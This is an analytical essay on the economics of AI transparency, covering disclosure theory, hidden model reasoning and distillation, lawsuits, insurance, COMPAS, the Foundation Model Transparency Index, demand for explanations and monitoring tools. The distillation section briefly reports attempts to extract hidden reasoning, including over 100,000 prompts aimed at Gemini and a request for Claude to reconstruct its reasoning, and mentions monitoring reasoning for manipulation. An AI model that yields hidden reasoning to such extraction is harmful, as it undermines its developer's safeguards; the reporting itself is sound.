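OpenAI's engineers can read the notes that its reasoning models write before answering, but customers see only a summary. According to a well-known economic argument, competition should end this kind of secrecy, because buyers ought to assume the worst about anything a seller withholds.

### How silence should become bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. In an invented example, four companies sell AI systems that differ only in how easily customers can understand them. Customers who could see the difference would pay 100 for A's system, 48 for B's, 28 for C's and 20 for D's. Each company can prove what its system is worth or stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers pay each company that is still silent the average value of those companies' systems.

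| Still silent | Price paid to a silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 49 | A, which would get 100 |
| B, C, D | 32 | B, which would get 48 |
| C, D | 24 | C, which would get 28 |
| D | 20 | nobody |

At first B prefers to stay silent, because it gets 49 by staying silent and 48 by disclosing. Once A discloses, a silent company gets only 32, so B does better by disclosing too. Economists call this process unraveling. It continues until customers can tell from D's silence alone that D is the worst.

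Unraveling stops early if disclosure is expensive. A company discloses only if

value of its system − cost of disclosure > average value of the silent companies' systems

If disclosure costs 5, A and B still disclose, but C stays silent because it would get 23 by disclosing and 24 by staying silent. If disclosure costs 20, only A discloses, because B would get 28 by disclosing and 32 by staying silent. Publishing a document costs an AI developer very little, but the cost in this formula also includes any business the developer loses to competitors who learn from the document and any lawsuits that follow.

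Customers must also be able to check what companies tell them. Otherwise D could claim that its system is worth 100, and they would have no reason to believe A. And they must be sceptical of companies that stay silent. If they keep paying 49 to silent companies after A has disclosed, B, C and D will all stay silent, and D will get 49 for a system worth 20.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are sceptical enough when others withhold information. In each round of their laboratory game, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or withhold it, but couldn't misreport it. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate.

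Players disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. The players who withheld numbers had predicted the guesses accurately on average, so their silence was a sensible choice and not a misunderstanding of the game.

A laboratory game is much simpler than a purchase, but American supermarkets once provided a similar test. The economist Alan Mathios found that before nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994, all low-fat salad dressings carried them, while many of the fattier dressings did not. The fattiest lost sales after the law took effect, which suggests that some shoppers hadn't realised a missing label meant a fattier dressing.

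Shoppers buy salad dressing often and can easily read the label, but a company that buys access to an AI model may never find out that it trusted the developer too much about how the model was trained. Similarly, buyers of complicated investments learned about poor returns only years later.

### Reasoning that a rival can copy

For developers of reasoning models, much of the harm from disclosure comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Written reasoning is especially useful for this. Suppose a rival asks a model what 9 pens cost if 3 pens cost 2 euros, and the model answers "6". A student model trained on this answer could reach it by subtracting 3 from 9 or by multiplying 3 by 2. Both methods give the wrong price for 12 pens, which cost 8 euros. If the rival can also see "9 ÷ 3 = 3 packs, and 3 × 2 = 6", the student can learn the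 right method from a single example.

In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a developer copying another model's reasoning may need relatively few examples. They trained an open model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions and the reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models had written for each. On a hard American maths competition, the Alibaba model went from solving 8 of 30 problems to 15. It had probably seen a lot of mathematical reasoning already, so the examples may have brought out an existing ability more than they taught a new one.

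DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran a more direct comparison with its own model, R1. It trained one 32-billion-parameter model on examples R1 wrote, and trained another from the same starting point by reinforcement learning, without using R1. The first solved 73 percent of the problems from the same competition, and the second solved 47 percent. This suggests that copying a strong model's reasoning can be cheaper and more effective for a small developer than training a model to reason from scratch.

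OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from customers in September 2024. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model among the reasons. OpenAI argued that it could watch for signs of manipulation only if the model reasoned freely, so it couldn't train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It didn't want customers to see reasoning without that training. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages, and said it had tried to compensate by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

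Customers who use o1 in their own software also pay for its hidden text. The programmer Simon Willison complained about this in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. These customers can't check how much hidden text there was or whether it was useful.

OpenAI did not say how much each reason counted, but its competitors' behaviour suggests that concern about copying matters a great deal. Anthropic showed customers the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but switched to summaries for most of them when it released Claude 4 that May. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries the same month, although some programmers protested that they had been using the full text to debug their own products. As of late 2026, most leading developers still show only summaries. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can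 read everything it writes.

Developers have also accused competitors of copying their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected might have contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning.

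Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these claims, and American developers have an interest in portraying Chinese competitors as copying their work. Summaries also don't fully prevent copying. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces new training text even if the original notes stay hidden.

Legible reasoning is harder to share than most readable products because the clear, complete steps that help a customer check an answer are also the best training material for a competitor. A developer can keep most of the value of being able to monitor the system by reading the full reasoning itself and showing customers a shorter version.

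### Records as evidence in court

Records of how an AI system behaves can be evidence in court that the company was careful, or that it knew about a fault and did nothing. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without stopping the conversations. In its reply that November, OpenAI said his chat history showed ChatGPT urging him to seek help more than 100 times.

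Withholding records can also be risky for a company. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot software killed a young woman. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it couldn't find a detailed record of the crash. Their expert recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla's servers turned out to have received a copy. Tesla called this an honest mistake. Most of the award was punitive damages, but nobody outside the jury knows how much the missing record contributed.

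Even a company that is usually careful might prefer to keep fewer records. Suppose it expects ten lawsuits. In eight of them, detailed records would prove that it had tested its system properly, saving it $1 million each. In the other two, they would prove that it had ignored a known fault, costing it an extra $10 million each. Keeping the records would cost the company a net $12 million in these lawsuits. But engineers could also use the records to find and fix faults before anyone gets hurt, which could easily be worth more than $12 million.

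*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 developers. Twelve disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. All 13 developers published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. Capability scores are also good advertising, which would explain part of the gap between capability and risk reporting even without any fear of lawsuits.

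Copyright law gives developers another reason to reveal little about their training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, whose lawyers had learned that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books. A developer that publishes a list of its sources may make it easier for other authors' lawyers to find similar evidence.

A new European law could make it riskier for companies to withhold information. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company refuses a court's order to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Judges would then treat withheld evidence with the scepticism that many of the guessers in the laboratory game lacked. The directive doesn't require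 a legible design, though, and a company could comply by handing over complete test records for a network that nobody can interpret.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to pay when an AI system causes an unforeseen accident, so they could in principle reward legible designs with lower premiums. Some have instead excluded AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley's broader exclusion, drawn up for policies that protect directors and professionals, rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI.

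Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because it is opaque. Dennis Bertram, who ran European cyber insurance at Mosaic, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the technology was "too much of a black box". But Verisk's clauses exclude generative AI whether or not the customer can explain how its system works, so they give no advantage to a customer whose system is unusually legible.

Other insurers offer AI cover based on performance. In April 2025 a Canadian start-up, Armilla, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the system later does much worse, for example if its accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. An insurer can price such a policy without anyone understanding how the system produces its answers. This cover may encourage better testing and record-keeping, but it gives companies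 little reason to choose a legible design.

### Charging for a formula that could be free

The motives so far concern systems that are valuable partly because they are hard to build. Rudin uses COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, to argue that secrecy is also profitable where a simple formula would do. Her three-rule list, which a court clerk could apply from memory, predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

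Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made a similar comparison in 2018, using records of 7,214 defendants from the same Florida county. A model that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions was right 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS, a difference of about 100 defendants.

The maker of COMPAS, now called Equivant, replied that its critics had misunderstood the questionnaire. It said the risk score uses only six factors, and the other questions help officials choose treatment and supervision. This is a fair objection to describing COMPAS as a formula with more than 130 inputs. It also strengthens Rudin's point about secrecy, because a six-input formula might fit on one page, and a competitor could copy it as soon as Equivant published it.

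The comparison also somewhat favors the simple models, because researchers fitted them to data from that one county. COMPAS had no visible advantage there, but the same two factors or three rules might do worse elsewhere. A county could refit such a formula to its own records, but it would need someone with the skills.

Courts have not forced the company that sells COMPAS to disclose its formula. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing even though the formula was secret, as long as they received written warnings about the scores' limitations. The agencies that pay for COMPAS can keep using it, but defendants, who have the strongest reason to read the formula, have no say in the purchase.

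The Arnold Foundation, a private charity, funded a readable alternative called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine published factors to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. No company developed it for profit, and courts can use it without a licence fee. It measures something different from the COMPAS rearrest score, so the accuracy of the two can't be compared directly.

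Rudin may underestimate what a company could sell alongside a public formula. Courts also pay for software, staff training and technical support, and a supplier could charge for those while giving the formula away, as IBM did with services around Linux. The supplier would still lose any part of its price that depends on courts not knowing that a short list would be enough.

### What the transparency index measures

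Researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers' transparency on 100 yes-or-no indicators since 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the example of whether a developer discloses the wages it pays people who produce training data.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
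| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | researchers | companies | seven companies; researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | original 100 | same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The rise in 2024 came largely from asking companies to fill in reports, which led them to publish information they hadn't published before. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. For example, a developer could no longer earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

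The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The second group may be more secretive, but the researchers also had no way to find information that existed only inside those companies.

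Some of the decline in transparency scores reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much training data it used. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4. Of the nine companies scored in both years, only IBM and Writer improved.

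IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and no other company got more than 46. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. If unraveling worked well here, the companies just below the leaders would disclose more to separate themselves from those at the bottom. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score, so customers could not hold a low one against them.

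The companies' explanations mostly concern competition. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google warned that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's size and architecture, could help competitors work out its methods. It also said disclosing its sources of training data could help attackers plant harmful material in them.

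IBM answered the same questions in full, even disclosing that its Granite model had cost about $10 million to build. That makes it hard to argue that secrecy is unavoidable. But IBM may have had less to lose, because Granite was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and competitors would have learned little about building the most capable systems from it. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

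The four companies that sell only to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that also have consumer apps. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than a consumer to ask questions. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

Wan and colleagues expect scores for training data to rise because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data. Their forecast was still untested in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) treated the 2025 edition as the latest.

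Even a perfect transparency score would not mean that anyone could follow how a model reaches its answers. Developers earn points for disclosing such things as water use, training costs and whistleblower protections. In some cases they earn a point by naming the supplier that holds information they lack. One indicator covers whether users can see the text a model writes before its answer. IBM's Granite earned 95 points even though it is a neural network, a type of model whose inner workings are hard to follow.

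## What buyers will pay for explanations

AI developers would have more reason to give up secrecy if customers paid extra for explainable systems. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of two companies competing for such customers, and finds that an unregulated market can serve companies and customers as well as a regulated one. The model assumes that customers want explanations, but experiments and surveys suggest that many people would pay little for them and that some would rather not see them.

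### Two lenders competing for a borrower

In the model, two companies sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. A customer values each company's offer at

V + θ × quality − price − t × (1 − ξ) × distance

V is what any such product is worth to the buyer, and θ (theta) is how much she cares about quality. The level of explanation, ξ (xi), runs from 0 for none to 1 for a complete account. If a lender's system scores applications on eight features, the lender might explain six of them or only two. Distance measures how badly the company's method of explaining suits her, and t is how much a poor fit bothers her. One lender might explain by listing what lowered her score, and another by telling her what salary would have been enough.

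In this invented example, θ is 0.5 and t is 10. The borrower is 0.2 away from lender A's method and 0.8 away from lender B's. V is the same for both lenders, so the table omits it.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (0.5 × 20 and 0.5 × 16) | 10 | 8 |
| Price | −6 | −4 |
| Poor fit if both explain half | −1 | −4 |
| Total if both explain half | 3 | 0 |
| Total if both explain everything | 4 | 4 |

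If both lenders explain half, A could raise its price by almost 3 without losing the borrower. If both explain everything, she is better off at these prices, but either lender could win her over with the smallest price cut. Full explanations make the lenders more alike, which pushes them to compete on price and gives both a reason to explain less.

The companies settle on their methods before the game begins, because changing a method takes a long time. They then choose whether and how much to explain, then their quality, and finally their prices, which are the easiest to change. At each step, each company knows what the other chose in the step before. A company's profit is its price times its market share, minus β × quality², where β reflects how expensive quality is.

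Suppose that customers choose mainly by explanations, that the companies use different methods, and that no regulator intervenes. Both companies then choose the same level:

ξ = 1 − 1 ÷ (36 × β × t)

Sellers explain about 89 percent when β × t is 0.25 and about 97 percent when it is 1. Their explanations become more complete as customers become more sensitive to poor ones, but they are never fully complete, even though explaining costs sellers nothing.

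A regulator that requires full explanations can do harm in this model. In some cases the price competition makes both companies unprofitable and they leave the market, so customers don't get the product or the explanation.

The results count less against regulation than the paper's title suggests. A mandate at a well-chosen level of explanation generally did at least as well as a scheme that let companies opt out. The comparison with an unregulated market also relies on a simplified version of the model, in which each company has only two possible qualities and two possible prices. In that version, unregulated companies with different methods chose the same level of explanation that a regulator would have set.

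### What the model leaves out

Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of explanations to zero because anyone can download tools such as SHAP and LIME for free. These tools only explain a model after it is built, whereas designing a legible one takes expert labour. Even a small cost could matter, because when customers choose mainly by quality, the two companies in the paper's model earn exactly the same whether both explain or neither does. If explaining cost something, each company might keep doing it to avoid losing customers to the other, but both would earn less than if neither explained.

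Mohammadi and colleagues also left copying out of their model, because in 2022 they knew of no case in which explanations had led to it. Since then, developers of reasoning models have replaced full reasoning with summaries, partly to stop competitors from training on it. A list of three reasons for refusing a loan reveals much less, so leaving copying out is more reasonable for lenders than for OpenAI.

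Welfare in the model includes only the companies' profits and the customers' satisfaction. If explanations also helped outsiders, such as pedestrians or a company that someone else's AI agents might attack, the best level of explanation for society would be higher, but the companies would have no reason to change the level they provide.

A less obvious problem is that every customer in the model buys exactly one product. In Mohammadi and colleagues' own example, the person who wants an explanation is a loan applicant the lender has turned down. She has bought nothing, so explaining the decision earns the lender money only if she comes back or tells other people about the explanation.

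### What consumers would pay

Sellers can take some encouragement from a game in which 449 Americans, recruited online, ran an imaginary lemonade stand (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*). Each game day, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser suggested how many to make.

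All the players got advice of the same quality, but with different labels. One group read only that an algorithm recommended, say, six cups. A second group also read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. A third group read about the data and that the algorithm considered their own sales and market demand. A fourth read about the data and that the algorithm was 90 percent certain. The last group read that the advice came from a human expert.

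At the end, the researchers asked players what they would pay to keep the algorithm's advice. Players who had seen no explanation of the algorithm offered 1.005 coins on average, while those in the three groups that had seen one offered 1.774. A coin was worth 2 US cents, so an explanation raised the average offer by about 1.5 cents, in a game where the best possible day earned about 10 cents.

Explanations also helped the adviser keep its customers after a mistake. On the seventh day it told everyone to make ten cups, and nobody bought any. The next day, the share of players who took its advice fell by 41 percent among those without an explanation, 21 percent among those who had read about 90 percent certainty, and 16 percent among those who had read about sales and demand.

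None of these labels helped a player judge whether the next recommendation was right. The vaguest label raised offers about as much as the more detailed ones did. A company could therefore get much of this benefit by adding one reassuring sentence to an opaque product. Ben David and colleagues, who all had ties to the financial software company Intuit, concluded that users often need only very general facts to accept a system.

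Surveys can test larger sums than a lemonade game, though respondents don't spend real money. In a conjoint survey, people choose repeatedly between invented products with different features, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects their choices. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, gave more than 1,000 Germans such choices between personal AI assistants. The respondents valued explanations, but minor costs were enough to offset that value.

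Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that in a similar survey of 833 Japanese adults, transparency influenced choices more than performance, price or energy use did. Yet the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, called transparency a secondary concern for many consumers and cost a strong factor. Such rankings depend on the options in the survey, because the gap between no explanation and a clear one may outweigh a small difference in price but not a large one.

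### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Companies buy AI systems for their employees to use, so it matters whether employees want explanations. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this with real money in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was issuing $10,000 loans. Recruiting News Network reports that there were 2,512 participants.

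Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could look at the ratings, and most could also choose whether to see an explanation. They could then follow the AI or treat the borrowers equally. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid.

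Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants looked at the ratings, but only about 45 percent looked at the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the ratings than the others were, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender as a risk. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI, which could cost them their bonus. One version of the experiment, described in the pre-registration *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), replaced race and gender with whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. In that version, the two bonus groups avoided explanations about equally often. Participants seem to have worried about what they might feel obliged to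 do if they learned that the AI had used race or gender.

An explanation can therefore make a seller's product worth less to the buyer. The borrower would benefit if the loan officer found the bias, but the borrower doesn't help decide whether to buy the system. Chan also let participants give up a little money to reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted biased recommendations. Their penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender were factors. Disapproval could therefore make it expensive for a lender to avoid an explanation, but only if outsiders find out.

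The bonuses were tiny and the participants were not professional loan officers. A bank employee might earn much more by approving the right loans, but she may also have colleagues whose job is to look for discrimination.

### An explanation that became more useful and less popular

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants had to guess whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, and they could bid for an explanation naming the main reason for the label. The computer then drew a price at random, and a participant bought the explanation at that price if she had bid at least as much. Under this rule, her best strategy is to bid what the explanation is worth to her.

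Participants bid once at the start, then received a private note saying that the borrower's two-year employment gap was due to a training programme, not a job loss. *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), the pre-registration for this experiment, lists a planned sample of 1,000 participants and describes the AI as trained on data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had been fired.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the AI's label depends on the employment gap in half of these cases and on heavy debts in the other half. Now that the participant knows about the training, she would expect the borrower to repay 80 percent of the time if the gap was the reason, but only 30 percent of the time if the debts were.

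| | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | repaid | 55% |
| The explanation names the gap | repaid | 80% |
| The explanation names the debts | defaulted | 70% |

With the explanation, she would be right 75 percent of the time on average, so if a correct guess earned a dollar, she should bid up to 20 cents for the explanation. Before she read the note, the explanation could not have changed her guess of "defaulted", so it would have been worth nothing to her except as a curiosity.

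In the experiment, bids fell by 25.6 percent after participants read the note, but rose by 23.7 percent when participants had first taken a short tutorial on the logic. Sellers have more reason to educate customers here than in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, where a company gains nothing by doing so, because a customer who understands the lesson wants more of what the seller offers. A tutorial is less likely to persuade a loan officer who is avoiding an explanation because she suspects what she would learn from it.

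A buyer may also be right to refuse to pay for explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade press article, describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals with AI help. By making bad advice more convincing, explanations could lead the evaluators to worse decisions than a recommendation alone.

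### What companies say and what they install

Managers say they value explanations. In *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, Berger and von Garrel (2023) showed 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers imaginary offers for a chatbot that would help their employees. Three quarters of them were involved in buying software for their companies. Each made ten decisions, choosing one of three offers and then saying whether they would buy it. The table compares the cheapest possible chatbot with the one they were most likely to buy, with prices in euros per 1,000 requests.

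| Feature | Cheapest version | Price | Preferred version | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic service | | 25 | | 25 |
| Communication | spoken or written | 25 | both | 50 |
| Adapts to the user | no | 25 | to the employee's field | 50 |
| Model | standard | 100 | for the industry, with the company's own data | 150 |
| Explanations | none | 25 | explains its conclusions | 100 |
| Reliability | 89–90% | 25 | 99% | 75 |
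| Total | | 225 | | 450 |

The managers preferred a chatbot that explained its conclusions, even though this added 75 euros to the price, while higher reliability added 50 euros. The researchers set these prices themselves, so the difference doesn't show that the managers valued explanations more than reliability. Nearly half of the managers accepted an offer in all ten rounds. Berger and von Garrel acknowledge that the prices may have been too low and that people may decide differently when no real money is involved.

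General statements of concern are weaker evidence still. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 85 percent of businesses believe that transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust, but a company can believe this without buying anything. A contract that lets the buyer withhold payment if the explanations are wrong would be much stronger evidence, as would a decision to reject a cheaper or more accurate system because nobody could understand it. Wright notes that vendors increasingly promote explainability as a "key differentiator", but advertising mainly shows what sellers expect customers to like.

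One large German bank shows what kind of explanations a company may settle for. Researchers followed it from 2019 to 2025, according to Recruiting News Network. An AI system decided which loans to approve. Loan officers could not override it, but they had to justify its decisions to customers. The system typically gave them a few bullet points with the rules behind a rejection.

The bank had a practical reason to want these explanations, because its employees need something to tell disappointed customers. For that purpose, the bullet points only have to sound reasonable. A loan officer who noticed that a rule made no sense for a particular customer still couldn't approve the loan.

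### Reasons that the law requires

US federal law has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also makes credit bureaus list the main factors that hurt a person's score. Mohammadi and colleagues report that these requirements led two large bureaus, Experian and Equifax, to work on AI models that produce clearer reasons. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), which tests a method of generating explanations for mortgage decisions, cites the American rules as an example of growing legal demand for explanations.

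A lender that uses a points table like SCHUFA's can find the reasons for a low score by checking where the applicant lost the most points. A lender that uses a neural network can use a tool such as SHAP, which divides the network's estimate among the applicant's characteristics.

| Application | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| An average applicant | 5% |
| The same, but with her inquiries | 7% |
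| The same, but with her debts | 6% |
| With both her inquiries and her debts | 12% |

The inquiries add 2 percentage points if they come first and 6 if they come after the debts, so SHAP gives them the average, 4. The debts add 1 if they come first and 5 if they come after the inquiries, which averages 3. Adding both averages to the starting 5 percent gives 12 percent.

Suppose the lender's limit is 7 percent. Without her inquiries, the network's estimate for the applicant would be 6 percent, and the lender would approve the loan. But she reads that the inquiries added 4 points and concludes that without them the estimate would be 8 percent, still too high. SHAP divides the estimate correctly by its own rules, but the result doesn't show what would happen if she changed one thing.

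*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations alone don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on. It cites studies in which people were unsure how to interpret the output of SHAP and similar tools. So a duty to give reasons creates a market for them, but lenders can provide reasons without making the system legible.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating design. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires suppliers to document them and design them so that the companies using them can interpret the output. Suppliers may still be able to comply with an opaque model and good explanation tools. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

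The delay gives only a rough idea of how companies would behave without the law. If they put off buying explanation tools until late 2027, that would suggest they wanted the tools mainly for compliance. But some may buy early to prepare, and European data protection law already entitles people to information about the logic of important automated decisions.

### What demand would remain without a duty

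Some buyers need explanations for their own protection. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a neural network that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where most survived. A hospital that followed the network's advice might have sent them home. Any hospital would want to find such a mistake before it hurt patients, whether or not the law required it.

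Some buyers want explanations that engineers and doctors can use to correct a system. This demand is weaker where buyers can judge a product by its results. Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has argued that people aren't very good at explaining their own decisions either, and that observing an AI system's outputs over time may be a better way to assess it. A lender with years of repayment records can do this more easily than a hospital, which needs the system to be safe for its first patient.

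Refused applicants would probably lose the most if lenders no longer had to give reasons. They have paid the lender nothing, and Chan's participants were least willing to look for bias when they had money at stake. A lender might still give them a short explanation to encourage them to apply again. Facebook gives its users similarly short explanations for ads. In an example that Mohammadi and colleagues reproduce, it listed three reasons for showing someone an ad, although its system probably used dozens.

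## Companies that sell monitoring tools and interpretable models

Sales and investment figures are better evidence of what buyers would pay to understand an AI system than surveys and laboratory games, because companies already sell products that promise such understanding. Datadog and its competitors sell observability tools, which record a running system's inputs, outputs, steps and costs so that engineers can find faults. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, sells tools for examining the numbers inside a trained network. Guide Labs, another start-up, has built a language model that makes its predictions from concepts, many of which have names. Of these companies, only Guide Labs offers a more legible design, and it has raised the least money.

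### One failed conversation

In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. On 14 April a customer asks whether she can return headphones that arrived on 5 March. The shop accepts returns for 60 days, but the agent tells her she is too late. An engineer opens the trace, the record of each step the agent took. The shop pays $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes.

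| Step | What the trace shows | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the shop's instructions and the customer's question | | |
| Search of help pages | "Returns within 30 days", from a page dated 2024 | 0.2 s | |
| First model call | a request to look up the order; 1,800 tokens read, 40 written | 0.9 s | $0.0060 |
| Order lookup | headphones, delivered 5 March | 4.1 s | |
| Second model call | "Sorry, the 30-day period has ended"; 2,200 tokens read, 120 written | 1.6 s | $0.0084 |
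| Total | | 6.8 s | $0.0144 |

The model applied the rule it was given, but the search had found an outdated page. The engineer can delete that page and run the question again. She also sees that the order lookup took 60 percent of the time, so a faster database would help more than a faster model. A trace would also show if the agent had looked up the wrong order, or had called the same tool forty times and run up a large bill.

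Suppose the search had found both the old page and the current one, and the agent still answered "30 days". The trace would show that the model had the right rule and didn't use it, but not why. The engineer could put the current page first and ask the question 100 times. If wrong answers fell from 30 to 2, she would have a useful fix but still wouldn't know what the network had computed. Tesla's engineers face the same limit when they replay a recorded drive. The model's written reasoning might help the engineer, but most developers supply only a summary of it.

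The shop pays for the trace and keeps most of the benefit, because its own engineers read the trace and the customer sees only the refusal.

### How large the business is

Datadog reported revenue of $3.43 billion for 2025, up 28 percent from 2024. Most of this revenue came from monitoring ordinary servers, databases and websites. In the third quarter of 2025, companies built around AI accounted for about 12 percent of its revenue, up from about 6 percent a year earlier. These companies also have ordinary servers to monitor, so the 12 percent overstates what they spend on tracing AI models.

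Larger companies have been buying the makers of monitoring tools. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May 2025 for a reported $1.7 billion. Weights & Biases sells software that records how engineers train models and what the finished systems do. In January 2026 the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse, which makes an open-source tool for tracing language models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, agreed in November 2025 to pay $3.35 billion for Chronosphere. Chronosphere monitors all kinds of software, so that price is weak evidence of demand for AI traces.

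Suppliers have also begun to agree on a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many observability companies support, is developing standard names for the items recorded in an AI trace, such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool an agent called. A company that uses these names can change its observability supplier without rewriting its agent. Datadog added support for the format in December 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have built OpenTelemetry into their tools for running agents. This support doesn't show how many customers use the format, and the project still classed the AI names as under development in early 2026.

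The text of prompts and answers may contain personal data, so the standard leaves it out unless a company chooses to record it. With the default settings, the shop's engineer would still find the slow order lookup, but she wouldn't see the outdated return policy.

### Goodfire's tools for looking inside a model

A network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. Goodfire looks for patterns in them that correspond to something a person can name. One of the simplest tools is a probe. Suppose a toy network's activity has only three numbers. Engineers compare its activity on messages that contain a phone number with its activity on messages that don't, and find that the direction (0.6, −0.2, 0.7) best separates the two groups. They then score the activity for each new message against that direction, using the same arithmetic as Google's RankEmbed.

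| Message | Activity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Call me on 555 0142" | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.54 − 0.02 + 0.56 = 1.08 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.07 |

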